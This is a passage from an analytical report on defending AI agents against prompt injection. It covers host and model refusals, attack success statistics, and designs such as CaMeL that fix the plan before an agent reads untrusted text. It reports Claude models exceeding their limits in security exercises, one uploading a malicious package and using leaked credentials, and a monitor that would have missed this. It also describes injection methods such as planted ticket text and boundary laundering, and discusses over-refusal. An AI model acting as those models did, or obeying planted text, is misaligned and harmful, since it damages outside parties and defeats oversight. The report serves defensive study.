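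Even some of the successes are hard to credit to a particular defence. Huang and colleagues attribute Cline's resistance to the file-reading attack to pattern matching in one place and to the model's refusal in another. The warning they quote ("I need to address an important security concern") reads as if a model wrote it. Claude Desktop declined to create the disguised link, giving as one reason that it had no access to financial systems. That reason would not have applied if a real bank's server had been connected.

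The script test also conflates running a script carelessly with following an attacker's instructions. Cursor and Cline ran the script when the testers explicitly told them to, which may be careless, but the request came from the user rather than an attacker.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment can't show this, because six of the seven hosts used the same model. It does suggest that a model's refusals don't carry over reliably from one host to another, since Cursor failed all four tests with a model that had refused elsewhere. Hosts give the model different rules and tools, and the study doesn't establish which difference mattered. Developers should still be wary of assuming that a refusal rate measured in another product will hold in their own.

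The journal version lists "LLM as Trust Boundary" as an architectural weakness. It also recommends Claude Desktop or Cline for security-sensitive work, even though much of their protection came from the model.

### When the model is wrong about its surroundings

A model may also refuse too little because it misunderstands its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model was told to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional company's machine and was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

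These were not prompt injections, because there was no outside attacker and the testers had asked for an attack, though not on real companies. But whether the models should have refused a particular step depended on whether the target was real, and the prompt had misled them about that.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time. It could recognise the evidence,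 but during the task it usually explained it away.

Correcting the model's belief was not enough to change its behaviour either. Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%, roughly as often as before. Adding a line that explicitly said the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Anthropic attributes the incident to recklessness as well as biased reasoning, which seems right.

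Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that attacking it was an authorised part of the exercise. It assumed this because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context window, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Hosts usually put their safety rules at the start of the context window, often much more than three turns back. The model may give more weight to rules in the system prompt, so these figures don't apply directly to them, but developers should test refusals late in a long task as well as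 at the beginning.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. The models also ran without the safeguards included in Anthropic's products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

A second model that monitors the first may not help if it relies on the first model's account of the situation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviours. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

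### Servers that trust the arguments

A server that trusts its host to have vetted a call's arguments is also trusting the model, because the model writes them after reading everything in its context window, including any hostile ticket. Syed's *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, describes this misplaced trust and therefore states that servers "MUST treat all tool call parameters as untrusted".

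Some servers have a tool that fetches a web page from an address the model supplies. Hostile text can lead the model to supply an address inside the server's network, such as the one where some cloud machines obtain their access credentials. An outsider couldn't reach that address, but the server can, and it will return whatever it finds there. Web developers call this server-side request forgery. Syed cites public reports of it in a page-fetching server from the MCP project's repository and in Microsoft's browser-automation server.

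The server can block these requests without relying on the model's judgement by looking up the IP address behind the name and refusing to connect if it belongs to a private network. It has to check the address when it connects, because an attacker who controls a domain name can point it to a harmless address during an earlier check and then switch it to a private one. It also has to repeat the check for every redirect.

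The mail server has no equivalent check, because an outside recipient isn't suspicious in itself. Even if the server treats the address as untrusted, it has nothing to compare the address with unless the call includes proof of what the user authorised.

The draft has no official standing and expired on 3 December 2026. Part of it was already out of date, because it requires servers to wait for the opening handshake that MCP dropped in July. The main rule doesn't depend on the handshake. It goes further than the specification's existing requirement to validate inputs by making clear that the host being authorised is no reason to trust an argument.

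### The cost of refusing too much

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that counts both kinds of error, combining how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. For now, the index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas where context matters a lot, such as data privacy, and lists malicious tool calls for later coverage. Those areas matter most for the support assistant, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle the supposed auditor.

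When harmful calls are rare, even a low rate of wrong refusals can block many more legitimate calls than harmful ones. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that checks calls and can block them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's figures for an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, a check with those rates would block about 40 legitimate calls for every harmful call, caught or missed. The paper also tested the check on tasks designed so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope wasn't, and found that it missed considerably more than Anthropic's figure suggested.

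The harm from a wrong refusal depends on what happens next. In auto mode, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. A wrong refusal might only require the support assistant's user to confirm one email, but it could leave an overnight agent's whole job unfinished.

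People are not obviously better than models at refusing bad requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is large. A developer who replaces the model's refusals with frequent approval prompts could easily make the system less safe.

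Better information can reduce missed attacks without making the check more likely to refuse in general. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic improved the check mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public or private. The check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The support assistant's host could similarly look up the outside address in a list of the company's auditors and give the model the result. But a host with such a list could also block the email in ordinary code, without leaving the decision to the model.

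## Whether a low failure rate is enough for a security boundary

Even with better information, a model will sometimes be wrong, but current models are wrong very rarely. Plenty of security products do worse than Claude Opus 5 did on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, where attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. The argument against using such a model as the only check goes as follows:

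1. The agent can take actions that do serious harm and that nobody can undo.
2. Attackers choose the text that the model reads, and can try again after a failure.
3. A low success rate for known attacks puts no upper limit on the success rate of new ones.
4. So the model should not be the only thing between a hostile text and a harmful action.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The first premise is true of the support assistant, because nobody can recall a customer list from a stranger's mailbox, but not of every successful attack. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. That would be embarrassing, but the user could probably retract the resignation by phone.

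Some agents can't do anything irreversible. If an agent only reads public weather data, or writes drafts for a person to send, attacks could succeed every day and do little harm. A model with a low failure rate may be all the protection that agent's users need. But the design already has a boundary outside the model that prevents serious harm, because the developer gave the agent no mail tool or a person decides whether to send the draft. That boundary is easy to lose, as it was for the support assistant, which became dangerous when the company connected a second server.

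### Attackers who practise first

A component that fails once in 500 uses is often good enough when nobody is trying to make it fail, but an attacker will look for an input that causes the failure and then reuse it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. When the organisers later reran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger from an attack that has already worked.

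Anthropic reasonably objects in the Opus 5 system card that its tests let adaptive attackers optimise directly against the test scenarios and make many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and every retry makes detection more likely. Dziemian and colleagues also gave participants advantages, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. The researchers regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

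This objection is strong if the attacker is a stranger who has to file one ticket after another with the same company, but much weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can pay for access to the same model, build a host from the public tutorial and test tickets on it without the company noticing. Practising on a different model can work too. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

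The objection also fails against an attacker who doesn't care which company is compromised. Anthropic points out in the same document that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Each agent encounters the attack only once, so there are no retries to detect.

### From fifteen attempts to ten thousand

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

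P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.002 and k = 15, this gives 3.0%, but the measured figure for Opus 5 was 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The measured figure is also below the calculated one for other models, often by a wider margin. The first three rows below use Anthropic's figures for the current benchmark, and the last two use older figures from The Decoder.

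| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some test cases are much easier to attack than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that for any single case, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But if many cases have very small success rates, they take many attempts to break, and the average chance of at least one success across all cases rises much more slowly than the formula predicts.

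Two of Anthropic's tests on Opus 5 show how much an attacker's success rate can vary between scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, against the model without added safeguards. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In a graphical interface, 0.54% succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of the scenarios in each test. The average would be of little use to a company whose agent resembled the one vulnerable graphical scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts, or 7.5%, succeeded.

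It's tempting to conclude that retries soon stop helping the attacker, but the published figures can't show this. Imagine two sets of test cases:

- **Set A:** in 3.3% of the cases, each attempt has a 6.1% chance of success. The other cases never fail.
- **Set B:** in 2.9% of the cases, each attempt has a 6.5% chance of success. In the others, each attempt has a chance of one in 10,000.

Both sets match the published figures for Opus 5, which are 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen. After 10,000 attempts per case, an attacker would have broken 3.3% of the cases in set A and about 64% of those in set B. The two published figures are not enough to determine which set is closer to the truth.

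Researchers have tried to find a general curve for such extrapolations, mostly for jailbreaking, where a user tries to make a model break its safety rules. Earlier work found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that this is a clean power law, so even for jailbreaking there is no agreed way to extrapolate from a hundred attempts to many thousands.

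#### The expected loss

When many agents each read one hostile text, it is safer to calculate the expected number of successes, because that doesn't require the attempts to be independent. If 10,000 hostile texts reach agents once each and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20. Independence does affect how far the actual number is likely to be from 20. It would usually be between about 11 and 29 if the texts were unrelated, but it could be zero or several thousand if they were all copies of the same text.

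The harm from 20 successes depends on what the agents can do. If each success produces an unjustified $100 refund, the expected loss is $2,000. If each one leaks a different company's customer list, at a cost of $500,000, the expected loss is $10 million.

The same arithmetic can support relying on the model. A company that receives ten hostile tickets a year should expect 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years, with an average loss of $10,000 a year. Many companies would reasonably accept that. But the assistant's vendor, with 100,000 such customers, should expect 2,000 leaked lists a year. The company's estimate also depends on its assumption that 0.2% of the hostile tickets it receives will succeed.

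### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

The third premise contradicts that assumption. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences rely on prompting, and one of these just repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

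A defender of current models could say that this evidence comes from weak defences. OpenAI and academic researchers now train models against adaptive attackers, with much better results. The defender could add that people who rely on a bridge or a medicine also extrapolate from past tests to new conditions, so it's hard to see why a good test record should count in other fields if it counts for nothing here.

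The record is some evidence of security, but weaker evidence than it seems. No attack succeeded in the 720 runs of the auto mode test that Anthropic commissioned. If the runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. But successes tend to cluster by scenario, so it's more cautious to count each of the 72 scenarios as a single result, which raises the limit to about 4%. Either limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test, and attackers can study the test report and try different ones.

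Within weeks, Rehberger's attack got past auto mode in most of its 15 runs. In a note added to his post on the attack, Willison (2026) agrees with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. That is a fair defence of the model's prompt injection score, but auto mode still failed as a boundary because the attacker's code ran on the user's machine. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* also suggests that benchmarks can miss attacks that work. The company reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon and knows of no other benchmark that has any, though as a security vendor it has an interest in finding them.

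The third premise requires only that nobody currently has a method for finding an upper limit on the success rate of new attacks, which seems clearly true. The argument doesn't need the stronger claim that prompt injection is unstoppable in principle. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that we know prevention is impossible in the general case, while blocking in specific cases is getting much better. The proofs published so far don't establish that prevention is impossible in general.

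### A bank clerk, a spam filter and a key

Other imperfect checks protect valuable things, so why hold a model to a higher standard?

| Check | Cost of another attempt | Does one success help against others? | Is the failure rate known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank clerk | High, since it takes time and risks arrest | Somewhat, but clerks differ | Roughly, from records of past losses |
| Spam filter | Almost nothing | Yes, against every mailbox with the same filter | Fairly well for current mail, from users' reports |
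| 128-bit key | Almost nothing | No, if each key is random | Yes, if the cipher has no shortcut |
| Language model | Low, especially in practice runs | Yes, often against every copy and sometimes other models | Only for attacks like those tested |

Banks employ clerks even though a good liar can deceive them, but a bank doesn't make the clerk its only boundary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker now and then, so ordinary software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human would have in the same position and give the agent those. The comparison supports the conclusion that a model shouldn't be the only boundary, but it understates the problem in one way. A liar has to repeat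 the story to each clerk, and the next clerk may not believe it, whereas a text that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on thousands of others within hours.

The spam filter is the closest match in the table. Spammers can try as often as they like, and a message that gets past the filter can reach millions of people. A filter that misses 1% of spam is still useful because users can delete the messages that get through, and the filter has no power to send money or files. If the mail program carried out the requests in those messages, the same miss rate would be disastrous.

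The security of a cryptographic key also rests on a small probability, but one far smaller than a language model's failure rate. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten billion of finding the right one. An attacker also can't learn from a wrong guess how close it was, but can often use a failed attack on a model to improve the next attempt.

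Cryptographers rely on the unproven assumption that their cipher has no shortcut, but they can state that assumption exactly, and experts have spent decades publicly trying to refute it. By the sensible standard in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a defence that an attacker can beat with a few days of computing on ordinary graphics chips doesn't provide the kind of security that cryptography does, however low its failure rate was in earlier tests.

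### Who thinks the problem is nearly solved

Some people at Anthropic come close to saying that a low failure rate is enough. Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu, who said of the company's main risk categories that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the announcement about auto mode should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". A headline in The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but according to the article, the perfect score depended on auto mode, and 3.7% of attempts succeeded without the added safeguards.

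Anthropic's formal statements are also more cautious. Its August post says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". When Rehberger reported his attack, the company replied, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee". Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he wants more independent confirmation. Until then, he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

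In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees challenging, and that it aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. That is a sensible aim for a vendor, but the expense deters attackers only if it exceeds what they stand to gain. Chen and colleagues measured an average cost of $34.90 per successful attack against their best model, and that amount wouldn't deter an attacker who could sell a customer list.

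The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams because the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to recognise a scam, the article argues, but only the vendor can fix the model. The objection is partly fair, since OpenAI's December post does advise users to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions. But OpenAI's March post rightly places responsibility on the developer who decides what a deceived agent can do.

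These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest. Wu compared auto mode with an average human reviewer, and Anthropic has good evidence on that comparison. OpenAI denied that anyone can rule out a successful attack. A product can spot danger better than its users do and still be unsafe as the only protection for a customer list.

In its May 2026 guidance, the US National Security Agency describes the security of MCP as dependent on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It tells developers never to trust the output of a tool or a model implicitly, even from a component they have already vetted, and to treat each output as untrusted input to the next step. Under that rule, the mail call that the support assistant's model writes after reading a ticket needs its own check, however good the model is.

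### The model as one layer

A model is unsound as the only boundary where the stakes are high, but its resistance still has value. Moving a host from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would greatly reduce the number of successful attacks on the same benchmark. Extra layers also help. In Anthropic's coding test, adding programs that scan tool results for planted instructions reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls detectors useful but limited, because they stop unsophisticated attacks but adaptive ones get past them.

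Layers multiply their protection only if they fail in different cases, and they often fail in the same ones. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught 6 of those. If the two had failed independently, the humans would have caught about 16. The testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

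This exposes a gap in the four-step argument, which is a reason to change a design only if a better check is available. A tired user clicking through prompts may not be a better check.

Most of the controls the NSA recommends don't depend on anyone paying attention. They include running each tool in a sandbox, denying servers access to files and networks they don't need, keeping tools for public data separate from tools for sensitive data, and sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only listed destinations. The NSA also recommends scanning outputs for prompt injection, but as one measure among many.

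Controls like these can have bugs, and developers can misconfigure them, as happened with test environments at Anthropic. But clever wording in a ticket doesn't make them more likely to fail, so they add much more to a model's protection than a second model would. If the support assistant's host had recorded at the start that this task may send mail only to Dana's address in the company directory, ordinary code could have refused the outside address every time. The model would still decide what goes into Dana's summary, so a hostile ticket could make that summary wrong.

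## Fixing the plan before the model reads untrusted text

A host that can record Dana's address before the model reads any ticket can also record every step of the task. The user wants a summary of today's tickets and an email to Dana, so the request alone is enough to tell that the task needs one call to read the tickets and one to send mail. If ordinary code then runs only those two calls, the customer's sentence can change the summary but can't add a second email, even if the model obeys it.

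### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may control it completely. A controller between the two models, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and keeps the results in named variables.

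Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs instructions for the controller to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1` and have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`. The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the real email, runs the quarantined model and stores its output as `$VAR2`. It sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready, and the privileged model then outputs an instruction to show `$VAR2` to the user. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only if code can check that output completely. For example, the controller can pass on a category chosen from a fixed list, because an attacker can't put an instruction in it.

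Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails if someone persuades the user to paste hostile text into the request.

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) pointed out another weakness. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and anyone who can edit the notes can try to make it return a different one. If this succeeds, the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

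### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL (for "capabilities for machine learning") that keeps the two models and adds a check on where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. No model has read a ticket yet.
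2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls in it.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in the format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, listing its sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records. CaMeL calls these records capabilities.
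5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

For the support assistant, the privileged model might write this program, in which `directory` is the company's address book:

```python
tickets = read_tickets(date="today")
summary = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Summarise these support tickets", tickets)
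send_mail(to=directory["Dana"],
          subject="Today's tickets",
          body=summary)
```

The customer's sentence arrives from the ticket server as part of `tickets`. The interpreter treats that value as a string and never runs it as code, and the privileged model never receives it. The quarantined model does read the sentence, but even if it does whatever the customer wants, it can only return text. The interpreter stores that text in `summary`, which the program uses only in the body of the email to Dana.

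The program can't leak the customer list because it has no call that fetches the list and no call that mails it to the outside address. The quarantined model can't put the list in the summary either, because no variable contains it. As with a parameterised query, this protection holds however the untrusted text is worded. The ticket that falsely reports a new address for Dana also fails, because the program takes Dana's address from the directory.

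The policy has nothing to do in this program, but it matters if the user asks the assistant to mail the summary to the account manager named in a ticket:

```python
manager = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the account manager's address", tickets,
    output_type=EmailAddress)
send_mail(to=manager, subject="Ticket summary", body=summary)
```

The output type guarantees only that `manager` is an email address, so the attacker's address also passes. The interpreter records that the value came from a ticket, so a policy that allows mail only to addresses from the user or the directory would stop the call. Alternatively, the host could ask the user to approve it.

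*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for what the program alone guarantees, which is that an agent's tool calls always follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches. Untrusted data may determine which branch the agent takes but can't add a new one. Control-flow integrity doesn't restrict the values in a permitted call, which is why CaMeL also needs policies.

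### Simpler designs with the same rule

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six ways to follow this rule, including Willison's two models and CaMeL's program. Not all of them need a program and an interpreter.

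The most restrictive pattern is the action selector, where the model picks from a list of predefined actions and never receives the results. This is enough for a customer service bot that only links to the right settings page. In plan-then-execute, the model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any data, which would be enough for the email to Dana. Context minimisation removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, so it protects against hostile users rather than hostile documents.

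The map-reduce pattern would improve the program above, where one quarantined model reads all the tickets together and a hostile ticket can therefore falsify the summary of every other ticket. The pattern gives each document to a separate isolated model, then combines the results with ordinary code or with a model that receives only tightly constrained values such as numbers. If the host summarised each ticket separately and ordinary code joined the results, a hostile ticket could falsify only its own entry, but no model could detect that five customers had reported the same fault.

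Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't expect general-purpose agents built on current language models to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents that can't do arbitrary tasks. This seems a small loss for a support assistant but a large one for an agent that people buy to handle any task.

### Security and lost tasks on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests support that claim as far as security is concerned. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise the attacks against each of ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall. By contrast, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini let 28.0% through after the revisions. Rewording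 an attack can get it past a classifier, which evaluates the text, but it doesn't add a call to CaMeL's program, which is written before the model reads any untrusted text.

The results for ordinary work are much worse. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59 and let through 4 of the 629 attacks. Progent, a defence that controls which tools an agent may use, also completed 59 but let through 24 attacks. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have caused it to fail some tasks. But Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL lost more ordinary tasks than any other defence on four of the five models they tried.

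The policies account for much of the loss in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with policies off. They also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack by what the attacker needed. In 97, the attack required a tool call or file that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, so fixing the plan generally stops it. In the other 47, the plan could already contain everything the attack needed, so only a policy could distinguish the attack from the user's task.

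In tests with GPT-5.2, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no added defence, which left CaMeL almost no successful attacks to prevent. The case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on attacks outside the benchmark, which the argument about the three-line program above also covers.

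CaMeL also uses more tokens, because the privileged model has to write a program and the quarantined model needs separate prompts. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. The extra tokens would matter less to most companies than the unfinished tasks.

Fixing the plan in advance seems to prevent fewer ordinary tasks from being completed as planners improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

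### When one agent instructs another

A tool can itself be an agent with its own model, in which case CaMeL's guarantee no longer holds, even if every agent runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted text in the database that instructed it to email the data to an outside address.

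The attack didn't change the programs that the coordinator and the database agent wrote. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a plain-language message asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as trusted text and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such group of two or more agents with an untrusted tool can receive a request that makes its plan depend on untrusted data.

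Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two arguments, an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the sending agent has to pass the summary as a variable, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and no policies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

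| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every attack that succeeded in the middle column used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

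CaMeLoT, another successor to CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches a call, so the program may run for an hour before CaMeL blocks its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a diagram of its possible states, then use software called a model checker to search every path through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the path and can write a better plan. The rules can also cover the order of events, for example by forbidding a plan to isolate a computer from the network before someone has confirmed the alert. Because the check simplifies loops, it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

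### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A fixed plan becomes less practical as the user leaves more to outside text. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three kinds. Some name the action and all its details, such as a change of address to a stated street. Others name the action but leave details to a document, such as "pay the bill in this file". The third kind leaves the action itself open, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list" at some web address. These open requests are the hardest to plan in advance, and they were also the most vulnerable when tested without a defence. The standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded against them 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

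Every task in the AgentDyn benchmark includes a step that becomes apparent only along the way, so the agent has to revise its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3%. The benchmark's design nearly guarantees CaMeL's score of zero. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out stopping for a new request. AgentDojo is unrepresentative in the opposite way, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. To judge how far either benchmark applies to its own work, a company would have to count how many of its tasks require one.

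A planner can get around part of the problem by writing branches for situations it expects. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied this to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, where the planner can't know in advance what the screen will show. Their programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. (A version based on FIDES, a related system that plans one step at a time, used 29.6 times as many.)

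Foerster and colleagues report that the defended agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. In the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the defended agent completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to this report's example, because an assistant that sends email can't make five attempts and keep the best one.

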